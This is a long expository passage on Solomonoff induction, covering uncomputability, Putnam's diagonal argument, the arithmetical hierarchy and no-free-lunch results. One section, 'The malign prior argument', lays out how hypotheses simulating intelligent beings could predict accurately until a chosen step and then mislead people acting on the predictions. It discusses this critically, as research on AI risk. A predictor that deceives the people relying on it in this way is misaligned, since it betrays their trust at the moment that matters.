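The error bound cannot be used to determine when learning is over, because it limits the total error, not when errors occur. Even with a known limit of 100 wrong guesses, as in the earlier example, a predictor that had made 40 could still make up to 60 more, and those could come next week or after 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The bound would rule out further mistakes only after the predictor had made all 100.

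Nobody can calculate the allowance either, because K is uncomputable. If a program could compute K, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print it. The search program might be only a few thousand bits long, so the string's complexity would be at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction.

No computable function of K bounds how late the last mistake can come. Take the k-bit program that runs longest before halting, and write a new program that simulates it, printing a 0 for each step and then 1s forever once it halts. The new program is only a constant number of bits longer. If some computable function of k were always at least as large as the number of 0s, we could solve the halting problem by running every k-bit program for the number of steps it gives and concluding that any still running will never halt.

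During the 0s, M assigns a growing probability to the 0s continuing forever, just as it would if they did. The regret bound still limits M's loss when the first 1 arrives, but that 1 can come after a number of 0s that no one could estimate in advance. The probability M assigns to a later change approaches zero as the 0s accumulate, but more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero.

Programs can approximate M only from below, as Legg and colleagues note, so anyone running such a program would also be unable to tell how far its output was from M's actual probability, let alone how far that probability was from the true one.

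### The malign prior argument

Late errors would be more dangerous if someone could choose when they happened. According to *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior may be malign in this way. Xu (2020) developed the argument with further examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

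*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which a single error could be harmful, even if the predictor's total error is small. People give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought. They then act on the prediction.

The mixture contains hypotheses that agree with the true environment μ until an important step and then depart from it. The simplest is "μ until step n, then the opposite". Its program must specify n as well as μ, which takes about 30 extra bits for a typical n around a billion. The hypothesis therefore has roughly a billionth of the weight of μ, too little to affect the prediction.

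Christiano describes a rival that would not have to specify n. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws. The prior does not penalise long running times, so such a universe could run until intelligent beings evolve in it. Suppose some of them work out that people elsewhere rely on the universal prior, and want to influence what those people do. They could simulate the people's world and write accurate predictions in the place the program reads its output from, until a step that matters to them. The program does not need to specify that step, because the beings choose it.

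The rival also has to be about as short as the true hypothesis, or shorter. The true hypothesis must specify the laws of physics, the position of the sensor, and how events there become bits, while the rival must specify its own simple laws and a place from which to read the output. The beings can write to whichever place takes the fewest bits to specify, and they can work out which sensor is worth imitating. If the true program has 1,000 bits and the rival has 990, the rival starts with 1,024 times the weight and keeps that advantage while its predictions are accurate. When it assigns probability zero to the bit that actually occurs, the mixture gives that bit a probability of about 1/1,025. The loss is about ten bits, well within the limit of 1,000 bits, and the rival has no weight afterwards.

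This would require such beings to exist, care about the outcome, predict another universe accurately and have a short enough program. Nobody has established any of these conditions. The last is especially hard to check, because no general method can find the shortest program for a given output.

One reply is that, by the convergence theorem, a hypothesis that keeps making false predictions loses its weight. In the example above, the mixture could make at most about 100 errors of ten bits each. This bound is reassuring for many small decisions but much less so for a single large one. More training data would not expose a rival hypothesis that predicts correctly throughout training. The theorem also assumes that the environment is computable, which may be false if the data depend on the predictor's own output.

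A second reply is that the prior may be right. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes his earlier view that this is not really an attack, because if the universal prior gives real weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose controllers will interfere, we should too. He has since changed his mind to some extent. The reply is only as strong as the case for trusting the prior's weights. Before the important step, the rival program and the true one make the same predictions, so their relative weights depend on their lengths on a chosen machine, as they did for the two programs that print 1, 0, 1, 0.

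A different difficulty, raised in the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the beings must understand the prior well enough to control its predictions while using less computing power than the people who apply it. One commenter accepts that a malign hypothesis would have to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor containing it, but responds that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

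Penalising programs for their running time would reduce the weight of universes that need billions of years to produce anyone. But it would also reduce the weight of the true hypothesis if that hypothesis simulates our universe from the beginning.

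## Can a computable predictor be universal?

M learns every computable environment, but no program can compute its predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out any computable substitute, because every computable predictor fails completely on some computable sequence.

Putnam was criticising Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define numerically how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam treated such a definition as the design of a "cleverest possible learning machine" and set two conditions for it. The machine must eventually detect any computable pattern, since human scientists would. It must also be computable, since otherwise no one could follow its method.

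### The diagonal argument

For any computable predictor, we can build, one bit at a time, a sequence that it predicts no better than chance. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits so far and choose a next bit to which it gives probability at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. The whole procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable.

On this sequence the predictor incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step. A second predictor that runs the procedure generating the sequence gives every true bit probability 1 and incurs no loss. The first predictor's regret is therefore at least n bits after n steps, so it is neither universally reliable nor universally optimal.

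A program may only be able to approximate the predictor's probabilities, and it cannot always determine whether one is exactly 1/2. But if it calculates the nth probability to within 2⁻ⁿ and chooses the bit that seems less likely, the predictor's total loss after n steps is still more than n − 3 bits.

We can run the argument against Laplace's rule of succession, choosing 0 whenever there is a tie.

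| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.585 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.322 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.222 |

Whenever the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, the next symbol is 0. The 0s are then one ahead, so 1 is less probable under Laplace's rule and comes next, which makes the counts equal again. The resulting sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., is easy to predict, but Laplace's rule loses about 103 bits on the first 100 symbols and about 1,005 on the first 1,000, slightly more than a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2.

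Adding the missing pattern produces another computable predictor, which a different sequence defeats. Suppose a new predictor gives weight 1/2 to Laplace's rule and 1/2 to "0, 1, 0, 1, ... forever". It gives an initial 0 probability 3/4, so the sequence constructed to defeat it starts with 1. That eliminates the added hypothesis, and Laplace's rule determines the rest: 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... This sequence, on which the new predictor fails, alternates except for one irregularity near the start. Adding it to the predictor too would have the same result.

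Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law like Putnam's example, in which the prime-numbered positions are red. His restriction makes the problem solvable for deterministic laws, since a program can list all the sequences they produce. But Laplace's rule still fails under this restriction, because the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... satisfies it, with each symbol depending only on the one before. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do so too.

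### Does scientific practice escape?

Putnam thought the hypothetico-deductive method could succeed where Carnap's could not. In his version, scientists propose hypotheses over time and always use the earliest one that agrees with all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it. This is the same rule as identification by enumeration, except that the list of hypotheses comes from outside the method.

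Sterkenburg, following a 1994 critique by the philosophers Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, replies that the hard part is producing the outside list. No program can list every computable hypothesis and nothing else, so the method together with such a list is uncomputable. If the method may take its hypotheses from an outside source, a Bayesian may do the same.

The two approaches are then equally powerful. For every computable environment, there is a computable Bayesian mixture that includes it and therefore learns it. But no single computable mixture learns all computable environments, nor does any single computable version of Putnam's method.

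### The move to semimeasures

The Solomonoff-Levin theory is an attempt to avoid the diagonal argument by enlarging the class of predictors. The idea comes from the theory of computable functions. The earlier proof that no program can list all total computable functions relies on adding one to the kth function's value at k, which doesn't work for partial functions.

A program can list all the partial computable functions, which may be undefined on some inputs, by listing all programs. The function that takes n and adds one to the nth function's value at n is then also on the list, say at number d. If it had a value at d, that value would have to be one more than itself. There is no contradiction, because the program never halts on input d.

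Levin applied this idea to probabilities using monotone machines, which read a stream of coin tosses and write a stream of bits that they cannot erase. The output probabilities form a computable measure if the machine writes forever with probability 1, and otherwise only a semimeasure. A program can list all the monotone machines but cannot pick out the ones that write forever.

A universal monotone machine can therefore use its first few tosses to select a machine from the list and pass the remaining tosses to it. If k tosses select a given machine, the universal machine gives every string at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the selected machine gives it, which means it dominates the selected machine. M comes from such a universal machine, which is itself on the list, so M belongs to the class it dominates.

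Putnam's recipe does not produce a computable sequence when applied to M, because no program can always decide whether M predicts a 1 with probability above 1/2. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the recipe to prove that M is uncomputable. If M were computable, the sequence built against it would be too, and by domination M would give all its initial segments at least a fixed positive probability. But M gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed positive number.

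### M's predictions are harder to compute than M

A program can approximate M(x) from below, but a forecaster needs M's predictions, which are ratios such as M(x1)/M(x). Better estimates of the numerator raise the estimated ratio, and better estimates of the denominator lower it.

For example, suppose a program has so far found lower bounds of 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.03 for M(x), which give a ratio of 0.67. It then finds programs that print x followed by a 0. These raise the bound for M(x) to 0.08, and the ratio falls to 0.25. Programs found later add 0.08 to both bounds, and the ratio rises to 0.625. The ratio converges, so the predictions are limit-computable, but it can rise or fall along the way.

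Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions from below. The proof starts by assuming that such a program exists.

1. Consider runs of 1s of every length, and approximate in parallel the probability that M gives to another 1 after each of them. M learns the sequence of all 1s, so for some length this probability is above 1/2, and the approximation eventually reveals it.
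2. Write down a run of that length, followed by a 0.
3. Search again among the strings that continue what is already written with further 1s. The sequence that continues with 1s forever is also computable, so M learns it and the search succeeds again. Write down those 1s and another 0, and repeat forever.

The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, and M gave each 0 a probability below 1/2. But M's predictions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, so the supposed program cannot exist.

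The search only has to recognise when a probability is above 1/2, so approximating the probability from below is enough. Leike and Hutter had already given a longer proof of the result, but Sterkenburg points out that it follows from Putnam's original argument. Putnam required only that one could compute how many further confirming observations would raise the predictor's probability above 1/2, not that the predictor be fully computable.

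### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies uncomputable problems by the form of the statements they involve. "This program halts" means that there is a step at which it halts. "This program prints forever" has a more complicated form, because it means that for every n, there is a step by which the program has printed n bits. Each further alternation between "for every" and "there is" can lead to a higher level. An ordinary program can converge on the answers to limit-computable questions, but higher levels require an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The simplest is a halting oracle, which determines whether any given ordinary program halts.

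Leike and Hutter locate four versions of Solomonoff's predictor in this hierarchy. One is M itself. Another rescales M's probabilities for the next bit so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff preferred. The other two discard every program that eventually stops printing, one with rescaling and one without.

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
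| M, rescaled | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M without programs that stop | Approximable from above with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| M without programs that stop, rescaled | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |

None of these classifications can be improved, although for the last two versions Leike and Hutter prove this only for particular universal machines. Their proofs use programs that print a short identifying string and then add a 0 each time one of an endless series of searches succeeds. Removing the programs that stop printing means determining whether every search in a series succeeds, and no ordinary program can converge on the answer in all cases.

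Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal predictor should at least be limit-computable, because an ordinary program can then serve as an "anytime algorithm" for it. We can interrupt the program at any time and use its current answer, though we cannot tell how close that answer is to the ideal predictor's.

Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster has to stop approximating at some point and issue a forecast. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the stopping times are uncomputable, a program can no longer carry out the method, which removes the reason for accepting limit-computability.

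No limit-computable predictor is universal among limit-computable predictors. Given any such predictor, a machine with a halting oracle can build the opposing sequence by Putnam's method. That sequence is itself limit-computable, so some limit-computable predictor gets every bit of it right, and the original predictor's regret relative to that one grows without bound. The argument with runs of 1s similarly shows that no predictor whose probabilities are approximable from below is universal among predictors of that kind. With stronger oracles, the same two arguments work at every higher level.

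M's optimality therefore depends on classifying predictors by how hard it is to compute the probabilities of whole strings, rather than the predictions a forecaster uses. This choice matters for semimeasures but not for computable measures, whose string probabilities are computable exactly when their predictions are.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

A more modest aim is to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers computable predictors that guess the next bit outright. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses.

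For any such predictor, we can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each guess. The predictor is wrong about every term of the resulting sequence. The program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity is at least n, up to a constant. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, even though it can learn some very complex ones, such as the earlier example of a long random string followed by 0s.

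Guessing at random does not help a computable predictor. A program can simulate the predictor closely enough to estimate the probability of each guess, then print the bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

Legg also shows that a predictor of about the minimum size exists. Let h be the number of programs of length n or less that print forever. The predictor has h built in. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of length n or less until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then finds the first of these whose output agrees with the data and predicts that program's next bit. Some of the h programs may stop printing later, but only finitely many programs do, so once k is large enough, only those that print forever can reach k + 1 bits.

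For n = 1,000, this predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. Most of those bits specify h, which someone would have to supply because no program can calculate it for every n and the predictor cannot learn it from its data.

It may also be impossible to prove that a predictor works. Suppose a system of axioms, such as the usual ones for set theory, proves nothing false. A program can search through all the system's proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print that predictor. The program only has to contain the axioms and the number n, so its length grows like log n. But any predictor that learns all these sequences has complexity at least about n, so a program this short cannot print one when n is large. Therefore, beyond some n, infinitely many predictors learn all these sequences, but the axioms cannot prove this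 of any of them.

Legg estimates that for reasonable choices this happens when n is around 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. That seems too strong for useful predictors, because the theorem concerns guarantees for every sequence up to the limit, including some that take extremely long to compute.

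Legg shows that the difficulty comes from sequences that are slow to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of length n or less for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The same method would work with any other computable time limit. The predictor still has an opposing sequence, but computing that sequence by running the predictor can take about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps at the nth bit.

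### M as the best compromise

Putnam's conditions are incompatible, but one could reply that M strikes the best balance between them. It learns every computable environment, and its predictions, though not computable, are at least limit-computable. Sterkenburg answers that one could just as well call M unsatisfactory on both counts. If the conditions are requirements, coming close to meeting them is not enough, and we should conclude that no universal prediction method exists.

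He adds that if we give up on computability, we might as well use the mixture over all computable measures, which is simpler and never loses probability. Leike and Hutter's results suggest a partial defence of M, since a program can converge on its predictions, whereas discarding the programs that stop can produce predictions that no program converges on. But this advantage matters only if convergence is useful when nobody can tell how close the program's current estimates are to the final predictions.

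Another defence treats M as an ideal for comparison. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call Solomonoff induction a formal optimum for inference in the limit of infinite computing power. They prove that, if it has access to all the information already available to the learner, its regret against any predictor is at most the information that the predictor already contains about the data. For example, a program with next year's sporting results written into it can predict them better than Solomonoff induction, but its advantage is at most the information it already contains about those results.

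Putnam's argument does not contradict this theorem, because the theorem does not imply that the ideal predictor is computable. But the theorem also does not establish that any particular approximation to the ideal predicts well. No computable predictor has M's universal reliability, and Sterkenburg argues that the notion of approximation is too permissive to help, because every computable predictor approximates M for some choice of universal machine and time limit.

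*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues for a related problem, that two defenses of Solomonoff prediction are incompatible. Defenders respond to the objection that M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and to the objection that M depends on an arbitrary machine by pointing to convergence in the long run. But the computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions. M can still be a useful standard for measuring what other predictors miss, but anyone who recommends a particular approximation needs a separate argument for it.

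### A shared clock

The computer scientists Jörg Zimmermann and Armin Cremers attribute the problem instead to the usual prediction game, in which the learner and the environment each wait while the other computes. The learner therefore cannot tell whether a bit took one step to generate or a billion years. In *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* (2012), they introduced a "synchronous learning framework" that removes this limitation, and argued that universal induction then becomes computable.

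The learner searches for proofs, from a fixed system of axioms, that particular computable functions are total. It uses the functions it has proved total so far to set a time limit. After n bits, it runs each program of length up to n until the program has printed n bits or reached the limit. It discards programs that contradict the data and suspends those that are too slow. A suspended program can return when the limit rises, but each return halves its weight. Every step ends in finite time, so the learner is computable.

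Zimmermann and Cremers prove that the predictor learns a sequence if some function that the axioms prove total eventually exceeds the running time of at least one program for that sequence. Stronger axioms let it learn more sequences. In the weak system RCA₀, for example, the available time limits are the primitive recursive functions. Peano arithmetic also provides the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows all of those. By Putnam's argument, no choice of axioms lets the predictor learn every computable sequence.

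A sequence is called synchronous if, for some constant c, some program prints its first n bits in at most c·n steps. For every c, n² eventually exceeds c·n, and even RCA₀ proves that n² is total, so a single computable learner can learn every synchronous sequence.

A clock extends this to all computable sequences. The learner records 00 for each tick that passes without a new bit, 10 when a 0 arrives and 11 when a 1 arrives. For example, a 0 followed by a pause of two ticks, another 0 and a 1 is recorded as 10 00 00 10 11. The record grows at a steady rate however slow the environment is, so it is always synchronous. Because pauses are now part of the data, the learner can check whether a hypothesis prints something at each tick and doesn't need to determine whether it will ever produce its next bit.

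The theorem is correct, but the clock limits only the environment, which adds a symbol to the record at every tick. The learner has no time limit for each prediction. After 50 symbols it may have to run as many as 10¹⁵ programs, so it could predict the next symbol long after that symbol has appeared. Legg had already considered limiting the environment's time per symbol but not the predictor's. He remarked that this makes prediction in the limit trivial, because his short predictor for fast sequences would succeed.

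Putnam's argument applies again if the learner must also make its first n predictions in at most d·n steps, for some constant d. A program that runs the learner and always prints whichever bit the learner considers less likely needs only slightly more time than the learner does. Its output is therefore also synchronous, or very nearly so, and the learner never assigns the true next bit a probability above one half. Legg notes more generally that reversing a bit takes almost no computation, so his lower bound on a predictor's complexity still holds when complexity takes running time into account.

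In later work, *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers do make the agent and the environment run at the same time. They model both as finite-state machines that exchange symbols on every cycle, so an agent that is still calculating has to output something in the meantime. Given a family of agents and a family of environments, they now look for the agent with the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the best agent for each environment, rather than an agent that succeeds in every computable environment.

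## What if the environment is not computable?

The convergence theorem assumes that a computable measure generates the data. This requires the probabilities to be computable, but not the outcomes. A fair coin almost certainly produces an infinite sequence that no program can print, but the coin is still a computable environment because every string of n tosses has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Examples of uncomputable environments include a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number and a source whose nth bit records whether the nth program halts.

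### The case for the assumption

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that we can safely ignore non-computable environments because a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church-Turing thesis. The original thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person could follow. Hutter's argument depends on the stronger physical version, that a computer could simulate any physical process. Rathmanner and Hutter call computability a very weak assumption.

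Physics gives the assumption some indirect support. Quantum randomness is no obstacle if the probabilities are computable. Classical physics is more of a problem because it describes a system's starting state with real numbers, nearly all of which are uncomputable. For example, a system could double a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drop the whole part. The dropped parts are the binary digits of the starting number, so an uncomputable starting number gives an uncomputable sequence. The environment is still computable if we also assume that the starting state is drawn at random from a computable distribution.

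Sterkenburg, citing the philosopher Colin Howson, objects that the assumption of computability restricts what the data can be, however general it looks. He also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". No finite amount of data can show whether the environment is computable, because any finite string has both computable and uncomputable continuations.

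### Regret on an arbitrary sequence

The main reply is universal optimality, which makes no assumption about nature. Let ν be any predictor in the mixture's pool, w its weight and x any string. By domination, ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), and so

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) − log₂ w.

This regret theorem is the earlier bound, with ν as a rival predictor instead of the true environment. It does not depend on how x was generated, so it holds even if an adversary picks every bit.

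Hutter applies this to the coin with an uncomputable bias. No computable measure describes the coin exactly, but Laplace's rule is computable and learns any bias. For a bias near 3/4, its expected loss after a million tosses is about nine bits more than that of a predictor given the exact bias, and each tenfold increase in the data adds about 1.7 bits. M's expected loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. M's expected excess loss over the predictor given the bias may therefore keep growing, whereas it would stay bounded for a computable bias, but the excess per toss goes to zero. The excess per bit also goes to zero in any environment, computable or not, where some computable predictor's expected excess loss grows more slowly than the number of bits.

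M's probabilities may even converge fully in an incomputable environment, as Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a source might print 1s forever with probability θ and 0s forever otherwise, where θ is incomputable. The measure is then incomputable, but both sequences it can produce are computable, so M learns to predict either one.

The sequence that Putnam's recipe builds against M itself is the other extreme, because M loses at least one bit on it at every step. A program that keeps improving its approximation of M could eventually work out any given stretch of this sequence and predict it perfectly. Ebtekar and colleagues calculate that to gain k bits on M, up to a constant, a short program of this kind must run for longer than every k-bit program that eventually halts. That time grows faster than any computable function of k, so although the sequence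 is a real counterexample to M's reliability, no practical rival could exploit it.

### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, but he argued that we should use it anyway because it works if any method does. His method, the straight rule, estimates the long-run frequency of 1s as the frequency observed so far. These estimates converge to the limiting frequency whenever there is one, and when there isn't, no method could have found it.

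Sterkenburg describes this defence as ultimately unconvincing. It supports far too many rules, which is a familiar difficulty. Adding 1/n to the straight rule's estimate after n bits, or any other correction that tends to zero, gives a rule that converges to the same limits. The long-run frequency is also a poor target for prediction. On 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the straight rule and Laplace's rule both converge to 1/2, even though the bits alternate.

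The regret theorem resolves the second difficulty, because the pool contains a predictor for the alternating sequence and the mixture's loss stays within a constant of that predictor's. It resolves the first only in part. Mixtures with very different weights all have the guarantee, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another. The mixture over all computable predictors is also not computable, so nobody can use it as a method, even if "it works if any method does."

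### When a rival converges and the mixture does not

One might want a guarantee closer to Reichenbach's, namely that the mixture converges to the true bits of a sequence whenever any predictor in the pool does. Bounded regret does not ensure this, even when the pool contains only two predictors.

Suppose the data are all 1s, and both predictors give the first bit probability 1. From then on, predictor A gives the nth bit probability 1 − 1/n. Predictor B gives every bit probability 1, except at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives 1/2. After n steps, A has lost log₂ n bits and B has lost the same amount rounded down to a whole number. Their losses always differ by less than one bit, so both keep a large share of the weight in a mixture that starts with equal weights. At step 1,024, A gives the true bit probability 0.999, but the mixture gives it only 0.666. The mixture's probability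 is again about 2/3 at every later power of two, even though its total loss never exceeds A's by more than one bit.

If the pool contains every computable predictor, no computable rival can converge to the true bits of a whole sequence while the mixture fails to. If the rival's probabilities converged to the true bits, then from some point on every bit would be the one the rival made more likely. The sequence would then be computable, and the mixture would learn it. But on an uncomputable sequence, a computable rival may converge on only some of the bits, and we can't tell from bounded regret whether the mixture converges on those bits too.

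### Patterns among unpredictable bits

In a sequence such as 00 11 11 00 11 ..., every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. A simple predictor gives each odd bit probability 1/2 and each copy probability 1, so it loses one bit per pair. M's total loss is therefore at most one bit per pair plus a constant. In principle, though, M could keep incurring a small loss on the copies, offset by a lower loss on the odd bits.

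Hutter asked whether M learns the copies, and the question stayed open for six years. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) motivates it with handwriting recognition. A learner sees an image of a character, then its label, then another image, and so on. The labels follow a fairly simple rule given the images, but there is no obvious reason why the images should come from a computable distribution.

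They prove that the normalized (rescaled) version of M finds every pattern of this kind. Let f be a computable rule that looks at the data so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, then the probability that normalized M assigns to the bits f predicts goes to 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof compares the probability of the correct next bit with that of the wrong one, at a step where f makes a prediction.

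1. Run every program until its output first contradicts f, and keep the output only up to that wrong bit. Each program now yields one finite string with a definite end, like a program that prints a string and halts.
2. M's probability for "the data so far, then the wrong bit" is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a random halting program prints exactly that string.
3. Changing the last bit of a string changes the length of its shortest halting program by at most a constant. So halting programs are about as likely to print the data followed by the correct bit.
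4. Along any infinite sequence, the probability that a random halting program prints exactly the first n bits becomes negligible compared with M's probability for an output that begins with them. (This step relies on a then unpublished result by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky.)

The wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with the correct one.

Without normalization, M can fail on the copying pattern because it reserves some probability for the output ending. Lattimore and colleagues first construct strings after which M assigns a probability close to 1 to the output ending. They choose a number n and build a string one bit at a time. Whenever the running approximation of M gives one continuation a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they add the opposite bit. Each addition discards more than 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, so the process must stop. When it does, neither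 continuation has probability above 2⁻ⁿ. But for large n, M gives the string itself a much higher probability, because a program needs only n to build it, and n takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits to specify. For n = 100, M's probability that any further bit follows is around 2⁻⁸⁶, up to a constant factor.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and then double every bit. In the resulting sequence, every second bit copies the one before it, but M's probability for the copies does not converge to 1. This failure seems mild, because the missing probability goes to the output ending rather than to the wrong bit. A forecaster who picks the likelier bit will therefore, from some point on, predict every copy correctly.

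The result gives no rate of convergence, so we can't tell from it how many labelled images a learner would need. It also requires f to be right every time. The authors left open whether it extends to patterns that hold only with some probability, such as copies that are correct nine times in ten. They suspect that the theorem fails if f may run forever instead of abstaining. Such a rule could predict all the 1s in a list of which programs halt by running each program and answering 1 if it stops.

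### An uncomputable source inside the environment

Suppose we found a box that prints the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a universal machine halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses. No program can compute these digits, but anyone with the first n could work out which programs of up to n bits halt. People who discuss Solomonoff induction online disagree about whether M could use such a box.

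Every hypothesis in M is computable. On the sceptical view, this means that none of them can represent the box as printing Chaitin's constant, so M must treat the digits as noise. If the digits have matched other events so far, M would have to treat the match as a coincidence and predict that it will end.

This is a mistake, because a program can use the digits without being able to predict them. It can give each new digit probability 1/2 and, once the digit has arrived, use it to predict something else. Such a program is an ordinary computable predictor, so M's total loss exceeds the program's by at most a constant. If 50 bits are enough to describe how to use the box, M falls behind a person who uses it that way by at most about 50 bits. Two boxes that print the same digits are another case of the copying pattern. The theorem on selected bits then gives a stronger result than bounded regret,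 which is that the probability normalized M assigns to the second box matching the first converges to 1.

The sceptics are right that M cannot predict the digits before they arrive, gives the infinite sequence of them probability zero, and never comes to represent the box as what it is. It may also be hard to turn the box's information into predictions. If the digits imply that a program never halts, we can predict that it will still be running tomorrow and on every later day, but if they imply that it does halt, we can't infer from that alone whether it will still be running tomorrow.

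The optimality argument allows nature to be uncomputable but assumes that our methods of prediction are computable. But people are part of nature, so if some physical processes are uncomputable, human reasoning might be too. In that case a person could beat M by any margin. The assumption still looks safe for any method that someone could write down as explicit instructions.

### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems are the standard argument that no learning method can be universal. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and a learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). A learner who considers all functions equally likely therefore learns nothing about f(0), and further examples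 at other inputs would not help. The guess f(x) = x seems natural and gives f(0) = 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (taking remainders on division by 19) also fits the three points and gives f(0) = 9.

Even if simple functions have usually been right before, that doesn't break the tie, because "simple functions will be right next time" is another generalisation from seen cases to unseen ones, and the same counting applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature's genes compute some function from the 19 inputs to the 19 values, and only creatures that give the right answer to the day's input survive. If the first generation is an even sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

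Hutter holds that these results don't threaten M because they assume a uniform distribution over the data, whereas M applies a uniform distribution to programs and uses a universal machine to turn them into data. That explains how M differs from the learner who learns nothing, but it doesn't refute the theorems. A uniform distribution over programs gives a strongly uneven distribution over sequences, and that unevenness doesn't come from the data. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this, and say that any method that makes meaningful predictions has to start from such a bias.

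Like every predictor, M has an average total loss of at least n bits over all strings of n bits, which is what a predictor that always answers 1/2 would lose. M beats that predictor by 20 bits or more on at most about one string in a million. By the regret theorem, M never does more than a constant worse than that predictor, and on a long string with a simple pattern it saves nearly all n bits. Universal optimality is therefore compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it means only that no computable predictor will do much better than M, and on most strings the computable predictors do badly too.

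## Do two universal predictors know the same things?

Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff mixture, so there are infinitely many versions of M. Whether two of them know the same things depends on how much agreement we require.

The weakest standard for knowing the same things is convergence. Two predictors converge if, in every computable environment, the difference between their probabilities for the next bit goes to zero with probability 1. Mutual domination is stronger for universal predictors. It requires the two predictors' total log losses to stay within a constant of each other on any data, computable or not. The strictest standard is identity, where the predictors give the same probabilities after every finite string.

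Any two versions of M dominate each other. Their predictions also converge to each other, since both converge to the true probabilities. Convergence does not imply dominance. Hutter and Muchnik's semimeasure W, described earlier, converges to the truth in every computable environment, as M does, but it does not dominate M. For most pairs of machines, the two versions of M are not identical, and their disagreements can be arbitrarily large.

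### What a translating program guarantees

Suppose a 1,000-bit prefix makes machine U₁ behave like machine U₂. Coin tosses produce that prefix with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so for every string x,

M₁(x) ≥ 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ · M₂(x).

M₁'s total loss therefore exceeds M₂'s by at most 1,000 bits, however long the data. The same prefix turns any program for U₂ into a program for U₁ that is 1,000 bits longer. The prefix that makes U₂ behave like U₁ may have a different length. An object's Kolmogorov complexities on two universal machines therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, a result called the invariance theorem.

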